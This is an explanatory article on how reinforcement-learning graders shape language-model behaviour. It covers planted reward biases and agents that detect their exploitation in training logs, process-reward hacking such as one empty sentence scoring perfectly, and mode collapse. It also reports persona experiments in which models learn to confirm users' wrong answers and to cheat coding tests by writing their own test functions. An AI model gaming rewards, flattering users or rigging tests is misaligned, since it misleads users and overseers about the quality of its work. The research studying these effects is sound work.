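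| Bias | What earned the bonus | VerInstruct | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Blessings or reassuring closings | not exploited | step 68 |
| Lexical | Particular words or phrases | step 116 | step 91 |
| Format | A fixed structure, such as three sections | step 301 | not exploited |
| Self-praise | Claims that the reply is good | step 478 | step 460 |

Wang and colleagues considered an exploit to have started once the gap between the biased and rubric scores reached a threshold and the feature appeared in a large enough share of the highest-scoring replies. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and chose the step that came up most often. The estimates fell within a narrow range in most runs, but on VerInstruct the format bias grew so gradually that they ranged from step 301 to step 443.

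The timing of an exploit depended on whether the feature already went with good answers. The researchers calculated odds ratios from the first 60 steps, before any exploit had begun. A ratio above 1 means that successful replies were more likely than unsuccessful ones to have the feature. The ratios for self-praise were 0.53 and 0.57, so rewarding good answers would also tend to discourage self-praise. The ratios for the lexical bias were 1.09 on VerInstruct and 0.91 on HealthBench, and the ratio for tone on HealthBench was 1.02. Within each set of tasks, a higher ratio meant an earlier exploit. Six runs with one small model aren't enough to establish a rule, but it is plausible that when a feature goes with good answers, training for good answers makes it more common even without a bonus.

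Exploits usually grew fast once they began. The feature's frequency rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps in every exploited run except the one with the format bias. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it succeeded in all 300 trials for the lexical bias, 98.7% for tone and 95% for self-praise, but only 66% for format. A larger bonus didn't make the format exploit grow faster. The format feature took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring replies whether α was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0.

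The model never exploited the tone bias on VerInstruct, even though it could produce the rewarded tone almost every time someone asked for it. Wang and colleagues suspect that phrases in that tone were too rare there for training to reinforce them. A reassuring closing, for example, is natural after a health question but not after a request to reformat a paragraph. Their explanation is consistent with the likely one for Larson's unused emoji.

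### Finding the exploit in the logs

The researchers could tell when the exploits began because they had planted the biases themselves. An ordinary developer would see only the prompts, the replies and the total scores. To test detection under those conditions, Wang and colleagues built an agent, a language model with tools for searching and analyzing training logs. It compared early replies with late ones to identify a possible change, counted how often the suspected feature appeared, and narrowed down when the change began.

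The best version found all six exploits. Its dates were off by a total of 120 steps, 82 of them in the gradual format run. Versions of Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, also found every exploit, but their total errors ranged from 198 to 420 steps.

Simpler monitors that examined samples from 16 training steps, one at a time, missed all three HealthBench exploits, even when given the scores. A kind closing in one health answer looks harmless, and the problem becomes visible only when the closing appears in more and more answers. All six runs in this comparison contained a real exploit, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

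Some of the damage showed up on ordinary tests. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the model that learned self-praise scored 23.7, compared with 33.3 for a model trained on VerInstruct without a planted bias. But on Arena-Hard, a general test that also uses a language model as judge, the self-praising model scored slightly higher, 10.5 against 8.5. The researchers suggest that Arena-Hard's judge may reward some of the same features.

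### One empty sentence with a perfect score

A grader can miss something important even when the trait is easy to check. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on competition mathematics using process reward models, which score each step of a solution. They had the final answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

One grader, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, checks for the first wrong step, and the lowest step score becomes the score of the whole solution. Within 100 training steps, a policy trained with this grader had a perfect reward of 1.0 and an accuracy of 0%. It answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This contains no mathematical mistake, so adding real mathematics could only lower the score.

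Here the policy lost its variety and hacked its reward, even though the trait wasn't vague and each problem had a correct answer. The grader measured only the absence of errors, and an empty reply has none. A warmth grader that only penalized coldness could have the same weakness, with a stock empathic phrase as the safe reply.

A second grader, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, estimates the chance that a solution will succeed. When trained with this grader, the policy wrote elaborate solutions instead. Its reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but its accuracy never exceeded 4%. To find out how much of the gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had another model rephrase the solutions without changing the mathematics. On new problems, the average reward was 0.246 before training and 0.641 after, but rephrasing reduced it to 0.472. So 43% of the gain depended on wording. The other 57%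 remained after rephrasing, but the policy's accuracy was too low for that part to reflect much improvement in reasoning.

These graders looked insensitive to style in earlier tests, where rephrasing existing solutions barely changed their scores. Those tests used a larger version of the Skywork grader, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, a grader that handles ordinary wording well may fail on wording that a policy finds by training against it. Testing a humor grader on a fixed set of jokes could give false reassurance for the same reason.

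### Citations, jargon and length

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) removed the trait from the reward. They trained Qwen3-8B to answer yes-or-no legal questions, but based the reward only on the number of citations, legal terms and words in the response. A wrong or missing answer carried no penalty, even though the instructions told the model to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No".

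On 320 test questions, the average reply grew from 107 to 193 words. Citations rose from 0.06 to 0.61 per reply and legal terms from 0.09 to 1.08. Accuracy fell from 50%, chance level, to 7.2%. Most replies no longer gave an answer, and the share with a proper answer line fell from 90% to 10.9%.

Sahoo and Shenk prove that leaving out the answer is an optimal strategy under such a reward if the omission carries no penalty. But their results don't show that the model learned to avoid answering. Replies were limited to 256 tokens, while the reward for length kept rising up to about 308 words, which is more than fits within that limit. By the end of training, replies filled all the available space, so the limit may have cut many of them off before the answer line. Sahoo and Shenk say that testing the trained model with a higher limit would distinguish between the two explanations, but they haven't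 done so. The model was right in 65.7% of the replies that did include an answer, but there were only about 35 of these.

Length had the smallest weight in the reward (0.3, compared with 1.0 for citations and 0.7 for legal terms), but it increased by far the most relative to its normal variation. Writing more words is probably easier for the model than finding places for citations. As with the format bias in CHERRL, how easily the policy could produce a feature seems to have mattered more than the size of its bonus.

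It was hard to tell by looking at the citations whether they were real. In a smaller set of replies, an automatic search found 12 case names, all in a plausible form. Five were the same name, *Boxx v. Long*, which looks like a memorized pattern. Some others resembled real cases, and the search had shortened several names, so Sahoo and Shenk don't call them invented without a check against a case database.

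They had also designed a score to detect replies that merely looked lawyerly, but it depended almost entirely on length, which the reward was already increasing. After training, nearly every reply scored close to the maximum, so they could no longer use the score to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

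## How training turns a small scoring advantage into a dominant habit

The earlier reward model adds 0.41 for a laughing emoji because raters preferred the joke with the emoji in 60 of 100 pairs. If a policy starts with the emoji in half its jokes and trains on this reward with a KL penalty of β = 0.1, it moves toward using the emoji in 98% of them, compared with about 60% if it copied the raters' preferences. The increase beyond 60% comes from the way training turns scores into probabilities.

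### Where training with a KL penalty is headed

Written out as sums over all possible replies to one prompt, the score minus the KL penalty is

J(π) = Σ π(y)·R(y) − β · Σ π(y)·log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

where R(y) is the score of reply y. A short calculation gives the best policy:

1. R(y) equals β·log exp(R(y)/β), so the score can move inside the logarithm: J(π) = −β · Σ π(y)·log[π(y) / (π_ref(y)·exp(R(y)/β))].
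2. The expression π_ref(y)·exp(R(y)/β) doesn't add up to 1 over all replies, so it isn't yet a probability distribution. Dividing by its sum, Z, gives one: π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(R(y)/β) / Z.
3. The objective then becomes J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*).

The policy can't change Z, and a KL divergence is never below zero. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π* itself:

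π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(R(y)/β)

For any two replies a and b, Z cancels out:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] · exp[(R(a) − R(b)) / β]

The first factor is the ratio the policy started with. The second grows exponentially with the difference in scores. In the emoji example, the policy starts at 1:1 and exp(0.41/0.1) is about 58, so the higher-scoring replies end up with a 98% share. With β = 1, the ratio would be 1.5 to 1, which matches the raters' 60 to 40 split. At low values of β, such as 0.1, the minority's taste nearly disappears from the replies, which is called preference collapse.

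GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) use this ratio in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* to argue that even a perfect training algorithm would reduce variety, so the loss isn't a malfunction. With a weak penalty, such as β = 0.001, even tiny differences in score leave the model with effectively one reply.

The same arithmetic applies to a rare marker. Suppose it appears in 1% of the reference model's replies and raises the score by 0.2, and replies with and without it are otherwise equally good. Its odds start at 1 to 99, and training multiplies them by exp(0.2/β):

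| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of replies with the marker at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 6.9% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 36% |
| 0.02 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

A modest change in β can thus turn an occasional quirk into a near-universal habit. At β = 0.02, using the marker almost every time gains the policy nearly 0.2 in reward and incurs a penalty of only about 0.09, so training favors the habit. The value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

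*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every reply the reference model could produce keeps some probability. The proof is correct, but users will almost never see a joke with a probability of one in a million. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a study of training on checkable tasks, uses a more practical measure of collapse, the effective number of solutions. This is exp(H), where H is the entropy of the distribution over distinct correct solutions. Two equally likely jokes count as 2 on this scale, but if one is 64 times as likely as the other, they count as about 1.08.

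The formula describes an optimum, but training often stops long before a policy reaches it. A marker that would eventually reach 99.6% might be at 5% when the developers end the run, and Larson's good-humored model barely used its most valuable emoji after 200 steps. But many developers who use GRPO set β to zero. The formula then gives no balance point, and any lasting advantage in score, however small, tends to push the marker toward 100%.

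### How a marker grows during training

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe the path toward the optimum with an equation from evolutionary biology. The geneticist George Price used it to describe how the average of some characteristic changes from one generation to the next. For a property of a model's replies, one training step gives

change in the average = Cov(ω, s)

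Here s is the amount of the property in a reply, and ω is the factor by which the step multiplies that reply's probability. The covariance is positive if the replies that gain probability tend to have more of the property. Soubki and colleagues call any measurable property a trait, so markers are traits too.

A marker is either present or absent. If a share p of replies has it, the equation reduces to

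change in p = p · (1 − p) · (ω₁ − ω₀)

where ω₁ is the average factor for replies with the marker and ω₀ the average for the rest. At p = 1%, the product p(1 − p) is about 0.01. At 50% it is 0.25, so the same training pressure increases the marker's share about 25 times as fast. A marker should therefore spread slowly at first, speed up, and slow down again as it approaches 100%. That fits the biases that Wang and colleagues planted in a grader, most of which the policy exploited quickly once it had begun. If p is zero, nothing happens at all, whatever the marker would have earned.

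The equation holds even if the grader doesn't reward the property itself. Soubki and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated policy that chose among 16 replies to each of 512 prompts. The reward depended only on a hidden quality. They also gave each reply a label that did not affect the reward, and varied whether the label was more common among good replies or bad ones. The label spread when it was more common among good replies and declined when it was more common among bad ones. They call this hitchhiking, and it may be how goblins spread under the Nerdy reward.

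In another experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained a language model on arithmetic word problems and tracked 15 features of its internal activity. Features associated with correct answers at the start generally grew stronger, but leveled off after three to five of the 20 training steps. The model's accuracy kept improving after that, so a side effect can level off before the intended skill does. The equation can describe such changes but not forecast them, because ω is known only after the step. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a related method for measuring which pressures in a training run make a property more common.

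GRPO divides out the size of score differences, so it can make ω₁ − ω₀ large even when the scores differ only slightly. Suppose GRPO samples eight jokes, seven score 7.0, and one with the marker scores 7.1. The mean is 7.0125 and the population standard deviation is about 0.033. The joke with the marker gets an advantage of about 2.65, and the others get −0.38. The joke with the marker would get the same advantage if it scored 17, because a reply that beats a group of otherwise tied replies always gets an advantage of √(G − 1), where G is the size of the group.

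Once the marker is common, the same calculation penalizes replies without it. If seven of the eight jokes have the marker, each of those seven gets +0.38, and the one plain joke gets −2.65. Training now discourages the last plain joke as strongly as it once encouraged the first joke with the marker.

Dividing by the standard deviation also weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward. The raw difference of 0.1 becomes a difference of about 3 in the update, while the penalty stays the same size.

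This enlargement depends on the jokes' scores being otherwise tied or nearly tied. If other differences among the eight jokes gave their scores a standard deviation of one point, a bonus of 0.1 would add only about a tenth of a standard deviation. Training could still pick up the marker, but only by averaging over many groups. The risk is therefore greatest when a grader gives most jokes the same score apart from small differences based on a trivial feature.

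### Why equally good jokes don't stay equally common

According to the optimum formula, two replies with the same score keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a second cause of lost variety, because a good but unusual reply remains unusual, and changing β doesn't help. But this doesn't explain how a common joke replaces others that are just as good.

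Zhang and colleagues propose that raters break the tie. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, and to accept it with less scrutiny. If raters carry this preference into their comparisons, the more conventional of two equally good replies gets the higher score. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias and represent it as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x) + noise

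The first term is the reply's real quality. The second uses the probability of the reply under a base model to measure how typical it is, and α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this reward into the optimum formula gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Without the bias, γ is 1 and equally good replies keep the same relative probabilities as in the reference model. Any positive α raises the reference probabilities to a power greater than 1, which shifts probability from rare replies to common ones. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, γ is 6. If the reference model tells one joke twice as often as another that is equally good, the trained policy tells it 2⁶ = 64 times as often.

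To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs in which both replies answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, then measured how probable each reply was under two base models. Raters gave higher helpfulness scores to the more probable replies. The estimates of α were 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, each with a margin of 0.07, so the result is very unlikely to be due to chance.

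Those estimates look close to the 0.5 in the joke example, but they are probably on a different scale. The researchers fitted α to log-likelihoods per token, whereas the formula for γ uses the log-probability of the whole reply. If "per token" has its usual meaning of an average, then for two jokes of 20 tokens each, an α of 0.57 corresponds to only about 0.03 in the formula. With β = 0.1, a 2:1 preference would still grow, but to 2.4:1 instead of 64:1. Typicality bias could then explain a model that tells one joke nearly every time only if the KL penalty were much weaker.

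A correctness rating is also a poor measure of how good a joke is. Two equally correct replies can differ in clarity, organization or completeness, and the better one may also be more probable, so part of the measured α could reflect real quality. Correctness hardly applies to a pun about coffee, so matching replies on it would still pair funny jokes with unfunny ones.

With humor, the bias toward typical responses could reverse, because people enjoy surprise in a joke and may mark down one they have heard before. But a rater who sees each joke once, among hundreds of other tasks, may find a familiar pun the safer choice. Researchers could test this directly by having one group rate jokes for funniness, pairing jokes with equal ratings, and checking whether a second group prefers the more typical joke in each pair.

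Typicality bias explains the coffee joke much better than the goblins. "It got mugged" is an obvious pun, and a base model probably assigns it a high likelihood. A goblin is improbable in an explanation of file formats. A general preference for typical text should have discouraged it, so something in the Nerdy reward must have outweighed that preference.

### Winner takes all

Training can make a policy favor one reply even when the grader has no bias. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) traces this to the expected return, the quantity that reinforcement learning normally maximizes. The expected return is the average reward over the policy's own replies, so each reply's reward counts in proportion to how often the policy already writes that reply.

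They analyze a simple policy that directly adjusts a separate number for each possible outcome. For two outcomes i and j with probabilities pᵢ and pⱼ, continuous training gives

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢ·aᵢ − pⱼ·aⱼ

where a is the outcome's advantage, its reward minus the current average. If two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more frequent one gains on the other simply because it is more frequent. That increases its lead, so it gains faster still.

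Suppose a policy tells joke A 30% of the time and joke B 20% of the time. Both earn a reward of 1. The other half of its replies are duds that earn 0. The average reward is 0.5, so each joke has an advantage of 0.5, and the equation gives A a push of 0.15 and B a push of 0.10. Following the equation from there, and treating the duds as a single outcome, gives these figures:

| Replies that are good jokes | Joke A's share of the good jokes |
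|---|---|
| 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 69% |
| 99.4% | 86% |

The policy has gotten much better at avoiding duds, but joke B is disappearing even though it was just as good as joke A. This collapse continues only while some replies are worse than others, so Sinha and colleagues slightly overstate the case in calling it unavoidable even when rewards are equal. If every reply earned exactly the same reward, all the advantages would be zero and, under the equation, the policy would not change. As the duds disappear, the advantages shrink and the last stage of the collapse slows, so a real run could end with joke B still in use.

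A KL penalty also affects the outcome. Sinha and colleagues state that their equation holds with or without KL regularization as long as the objective remains expected return, but adding the penalty to the objective changes it. They acknowledge elsewhere that the penalty opposes the collapse. The formula for the optimum implies that equally rewarded jokes should eventually return to their reference ratio, here 3 to 2. The winner-takes-all effect is therefore most relevant to training with no penalty or a very weak one.

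The researchers also tested the prediction outside language. In a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarding regions, a policy trained with GRPO almost always went to just one of them, despite a bonus for random behavior, which developers often add to encourage exploration.

An alternative that has become rare is hard to recover, probably for the same reason that Larson's policy didn't learn to use its most valuable emoji. If the policy tells a joke once in 10,000 replies, about one in 600 groups of 16 rollouts will include it.

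This analysis treats each prompt separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for all of them. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) examines models trained without correct answers, where a response is rewarded for matching the model's own majority answer. Training can make all the problems collapse onto the same answer, whereas each would settle on its own most common answer if the problems didn't affect each other. The researchers traced this collapse to a direction shared by the updates for different problems. Removing that direction prevented the collapse, and adding it back caused the collapse again. A larger training set made the collapse worse. A similar effect could help an emoji spread to thousands of different jokes, although the study didn't test markers of style.

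### How far chance picks the winner

If a small early lead can decide the outcome, luck in the first rollouts should matter. Suppose a policy tells each of two equally good jokes in 1% of its rollouts. In 47% of training runs, the first 100 rollouts would include one joke but not the other, so only one could have been rewarded by then.

In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) ran an unusually large number of repeated trials with Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model. The model scored each of its own answers from 0 to 9, with no criteria, and that score became the reward. Most of the 2,400 prompts were about the model itself, its welfare or its views on AI risk, and others were moral dilemmas. In 30 runs, Zhong told the model when requesting a score that it was being trained and could use this chance to shape itself. In another 30, Zhong simply asked what reward the answer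 deserved.

All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but all ended somewhat differently. One model claimed human feelings, another said it loved the universe, and another became a Party loyalist. One wrote hyphenated nonsense, and another praised itself with the line "Here is a complete and well-structured draft and a full Band 10/10." Before training, the model had always identified itself as Qwen3.5. Afterward, the identities included Llama-3 and the Guardian Angel of China.

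Within each set of 30, the runs differed in little besides random sampling, so chance must have played a large part in the results. But the model graded its own answers, so the grader changed as the model trained. A model that had drifted toward blissful answers might also have started to rate bliss more highly, which would have driven the runs further apart. A fixed humor grader would instead pull every run in the same direction. Zhong calls the work a toy project and didn't test most of the design choices, so it's unclear how much the changing grader contributed to the differences.

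Chance had less influence in a similar experiment with a fixed goal. *What am I, if not an AI?* describes training two models not to identify themselves as language models, without telling them what to be instead. Mistral 7B Instruct became the same character, a Catholic American woman, in most runs. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct produced a wider range of characters, mostly rural working-class Americans. The reward allowed almost any character, so Mistral was probably much more likely to produce one character than any other before training, while Llama probably had several with closer odds.

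The coffee joke that Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT share also seems to have had a head start. If the winning joke had been a matter of chance in each company's training, the three models would probably have ended up with different jokes. They learned from much of the same public text, and a pun that was already common there could have won in every run. Training one company's model on another's output could also spread a joke, but that wouldn't explain how the joke became dominant in the first model.

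The cause of the goblin habit is harder to determine. OpenAI's models used the word far more than other companies' models did, which is consistent with either an accident of training or a peculiar grader. Successive GPT models don't count as separate trials, because habits can pass from one to the next through recycled rollouts. OpenAI could find out by repeating the Nerdy training from the same starting model with different random seeds. If every run produced goblins, the reward or the starting model would be the cause, but if other runs produced wizards or robots, the goblins would be largely due to chance.

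### Exactly checkable rewards also narrow behavior

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the loss of variety depends on rewarding something vague, like humor. It uses problems that have several correct solutions and a reward that a program can check exactly. In one type, the model colors a graph (a set of points joined by lines) so that no two connected points have the same color. A graph might have six valid colorings, and each earns the full reward. Other types include arithmetic puzzles, algebra, Python code and choosing ingredients within limits.

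For each answer, a program reports whether it is correct and which solution it uses, so a change of wording doesn't count as variety. The researchers' main measure is the probability that two correct answers to the same problem use different solutions:

PCMD = 1 − Σ q_c²

where q_c is the share of correct answers that use solution c. If the model always gives one solution, PCMD is 0. If it divides its correct answers evenly between two, PCMD is 0.5. Because the measure counts only correct answers, a model can't lower it just by making fewer mistakes.

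Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on five types of problem with three training methods. The model's solutions became less varied in 14 of the 15 combinations of problem type and method. Before training, it solved 73 of 128 Python test problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, it did so for as few as 22.

d'Aliberti and colleagues attribute the collapse to the winner-takes-all process, and show that in the same kind of simplified model, the correct solution that starts out most common eventually takes over. The reward doesn't favor repetition, since a policy that spreads its answers over all six colorings scores as well as one that always uses the same coloring. Typicality bias can't have entered through the reward either, because no human rated these answers. The collapse also doesn't require GRPO's division by the standard deviation, since it happens with Dr. GRPO, which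 omits that step.

More training didn't bring the lost solutions back. After eight passes through the training problems, the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, had an average PCMD of 0.004, meaning that only about one in 250 pairs of correct answers to the same problem differed. Extending training to 12 passes raised this only to 0.013, and sampling 24 answers per group instead of 16 raised it to 0.008. In Python, only 1.5% of the updates contained any training signal from new answers, because nearly every group was entirely right or entirely wrong. A stronger KL penalty preserved more variety, as the optimum formula predicts, but somewhat reduced correctness.

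Large commercial models show the same pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 harder coloring problems eight times each and got all 1,024 answers right, but each set of eight contained an average of only 1.16 different colorings. In 512 attempts at each Python problem, it found between one and four of several hundred solutions. These tests looked only at finished models, so they don't show which stage of training narrowed the answers. Different models favored different solutions, whereas the three chatbots all favored the same coffee joke. Chance or differences in the models' starting points may therefore matter more when no solution has a large head start.

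Behavior can therefore narrow even when the reward is precise, though vagueness may make the narrowing worse if raters break ties in favor of the familiar. Vagueness has more effect on which behavior the policy settles on. A policy rewarded for coloring graphs can become repetitive, but the coloring it repeats has to be valid, whereas one rewarded by a humor grader can settle on anything the grader likes, including an emoji after a joke that isn't funny.

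An exact check doesn't rule out markers entirely. Soubki and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct four-option arithmetic questions, each with a suggestion such as "Another person suggested D." The reward depended only on whether the answer was right. The suggestion was correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The researchers then tested the model with wrong suggestions and counted how often its answer changed to match when the suggestion changed.

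Models trained with suggestions that were correct at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong one. Presumably, copying a suggestion was easier for the small model than doing the arithmetic, and it earned enough reward. When suggestions were correct 10% or 25% of the time, no better than guessing among four options, changing the suggestion had almost no effect by the end of training. So even a perfectly accurate reward taught the model a shortcut, but only when the shortcut led to enough right answers.

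## How a rewarded habit spreads to settings where it was never rewarded

A chatbot uses the same weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, for all its personalities. So when training makes "goblin" more likely after the Nerdy prompt, it changes weights that also produce replies under every other prompt. The reward doesn't penalize any spread of the habit to those prompts, because it scores only replies written under Nerdy.

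A habit can spread because the model uses the same weights in every setting, but not every habit does. A model can learn to use a word only after a certain prompt, just as it can learn to write French only to people who write in French.

### Distance from the default persona

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues propose that whether a habit spreads depends on the model's default persona, the helpful assistant that answers when there is no system prompt. They think this persona also influences replies under other prompts. If a training prompt brings out a character close to the default, training changes the part shared across prompts and the habit spreads. If the prompt brings out a character less like the default, the habit tends to stay with that character.

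An early test showed that a default can persist even when the system prompt contradicts it. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, without a system prompt, to accept harmful requests, and it then accepted all of them. When a system prompt told it to refuse, it still accepted 26.2%, whereas the original model accepted none with the same prompt.

The main experiment used two small chat models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and four behaviors: mentioning goblins, keeping reasoning short, confirming a user's wrong answer, and writing code that passes only the visible tests. A separate copy of each model was trained for each behavior under each of 15 system prompts, for a total of 120 copies. The prompts included "You are a helpful assistant", several characters such as an angel and a merchant, and the opening words of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt.

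They then measured how closely each habit stayed with its training prompt:

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

A model that mentions goblins in 60% of replies under its training prompt and 50% under other prompts has a narrowness of 10 percentage points. This comparison excludes prompts that explicitly ask for the behavior. For the reasoning task, the researchers compared lengths instead of rates.

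To measure how far a prompt takes a model from its default, they looked at its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. They ran 10,000 passages of web text through the model under the prompt and averaged the activations at the last input token. They did the same without a system prompt and compared the two averages:

persona distance = 1 − cosine of the angle between the two averages

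The distance is 0 if the averages point in the same direction. The researchers averaged it over a band of middle layers and measured it before teaching the model any habit.

Habits learned under more distant prompts were narrower, with an average correlation across the four behaviors of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Squaring these figures suggests that distance accounts for roughly half of the variation in narrowness in Qwen and a third in Llama. Zhao and colleagues therefore use distance to judge which prompts will spread a habit more, but not to predict how far a particular habit will spread.

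Training a model to mention goblins under the opening words of the Nerdy prompt gave a narrowness of 61.9 points, so most of the habit stayed with that prompt. OpenAI found that goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. The two findings are compatible because even a large proportional rise from a very low rate leaves few mentions without the prompt.

### Does moving a prompt closer to the default spread the habit?

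A correlation can't show that distance causes the difference, so the researchers tried changing it. In one test they first trained the model on goblins without a system prompt, then trained it on goblins again under a persona prompt. Narrowness fell to 4.8 points, compared with 63.5 when they skipped the first stage. The underlying rates, averaged over three persona prompts, are more informative:

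| Goblin training | Mentions under the persona prompt | Mentions under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Without a system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Under the persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Both, in that order | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Much of the drop in narrowness is unsurprising, since the first stage alone taught the model to mention goblins everywhere. But the second stage, which by itself produced almost no mentions under other prompts, added about 22 points there when it followed the first. Earlier training can therefore change how far a later habit spreads, even when the two habits differ. For example, goblin training without a system prompt reduced the narrowness of later flattery training from 20.7 to 7.4 points.

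ChatGPT was already using "gremlin" in 2024. If earlier training had made creature words part of its default persona, the habit reinforced by the Nerdy reward may have spread further than it would have in a model without that training.

A second test moved a persona toward the default without teaching it any of the four behaviors. The researchers trained the model to answer under the playful-mentor prompt as it would without one, using 8,000 passages of web text. The distance fell from 0.0221 to 0.0014. They then taught the model each habit under that prompt:

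| Habit | Narrowness without the first step | Narrowness with it |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioning goblins | 61.9 | 51.3 |
| Confirming wrong answers | 26.0 | 5.6 |
| Cheating on coding tests | 18.5 | −0.1 |

The habits also spread further with the two other persona prompts tested this way. But the goblin habit stayed fairly narrow even after the distance had almost disappeared, so something else must have tied it to the prompt. As a control, the researchers aligned two unrelated personas with each other, which barely changed the playful mentor's distance. Flattery still became less narrow, at 16.9 points, so extra training may account for some of that effect.

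The researchers also looked for the part of the input that each habit depended on. They ran a trained model but replaced its activations at one layer with those of the original model reading the same text. If the habit weakened, those activations had helped to produce it. For narrow habits, replacing activations at the system prompt had the larger effect. For broad habits, replacing them at the short marker that opens the assistant's reply had the larger effect. This marker is the same in every conversation, so a habit that depends on it can appear under any prompt. In a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests under "You are a helpful assistant", replacing the marker's activations at a single layer reduced cheating from 72% to 46%.

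### Keeping the default where it was

If habits spread by changing the default persona, developers could try to hold it in place. Zhao and colleagues add a KL penalty for this, which they call persona-preserving regularization. An ordinary KL penalty applies to replies under the training prompt, so it also resists the behavior the developers want. This one applies to replies without a system prompt:

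loss = usual training loss + KL(original model without a prompt ‖ trained model without a prompt)

They tested it with goblin training under "You are a helpful assistant", which normally spreads widely:

| Model | Penalty | Mentions under the training prompt | Mentions under other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | no | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | yes | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | no | 60.1% | 50.5% |
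| Llama-3.1-8B | yes | 64.0% | 6.1% |

The penalty applied only to replies without a system prompt, but it also protected characters such as a noir detective. Mixing the original model's own replies into the training data worked about as well.

The researchers then used a version of the penalty in reinforcement learning on programming problems. The grader had a loophole that let the model get full marks by writing its own test function. With ordinary GRPO, Qwen3-4B cheated this way in 49.8% of replies under the training prompt, and in 53.6% when a prompt told it not to. With the new penalty, it cheated in at most 0.2% of replies under each of the four prompts tested. Accuracy under the training prompt was 44.2%, close to the 45.4% from ordinary GRPO and above the original 38.0%. An ordinary KL penalty also stopped the cheating, but accuracy reached only 40.7%. These accuracy differences are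 uncertain because results varied by several points between repeated runs.

In this experiment the penalty suppressed the habit even under the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues suspect that it made cheating too rare for the reward to reinforce. With a style reward, though, if the policy needs to become more playful, a penalty that makes new behavior rare might block the playfulness as well as the mentions of goblins. The penalty also preserves the model's default behavior, so it wouldn't remove an existing habit of mentioning gremlins.

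Another approach names the unwanted trait in the training prompt. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes models trained on insecure code with a prompt that called them malicious and evil. They showed no broader misbehavior under ordinary prompts, but the prompt "You are evil" easily brought it out, and "You write insecure code" did to some degree. The models had learned the trait but mostly expressed it when a prompt suggested it. In the programming experiment above, this approach was less reliable than the new penalty, and cheating without a system prompt still averaged 23.3%.

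*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), which uses a specially trained word as the label, gives some independent support for a shared default. Models whose unprompted activations had moved further toward recklessness also showed more of the trait without the label. Rank correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.94 across six combinations of model and task, although each compared only six training variants.

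The persona experiments used models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and larger models may separate their personas better or worse. The goblin models learned by imitating replies that all mentioned goblins, whereas a reward acts only on replies the policy itself writes. The programming experiment shows that a rewarded habit can spread too, but it used only one training prompt, so it can't show whether persona distance has the same effect when a habit is rewarded.

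### When replies become training data

The imitation examples are closer to the feedback loop that OpenAI described, in which rewarded replies become data for supervised fine-tuning. Qwen3-4B wrote these examples itself, under a prompt that made it a nerdy mentor and told it always to include a goblin. The researchers then replaced that prompt with others and trained the model on the replies. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 56% of replies under that prompt and 39.4% elsewhere, as the table above shows. Training on recycled replies can therefore spread a habit beyond the prompt that produced it. But a real dataset would have goblins in only a few examples, so the habit would also need to become more common.

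Copying alone doesn't make a rare word more common on average. If one reply in 1,000 contains the word, about one in 1,000 recycled examples should too. But a sample of 1,000 replies has a 37% chance of containing none, and a model trained only on that sample may never use the word again. Common words rarely disappear this way, so repeated copying tends to remove rare words first.

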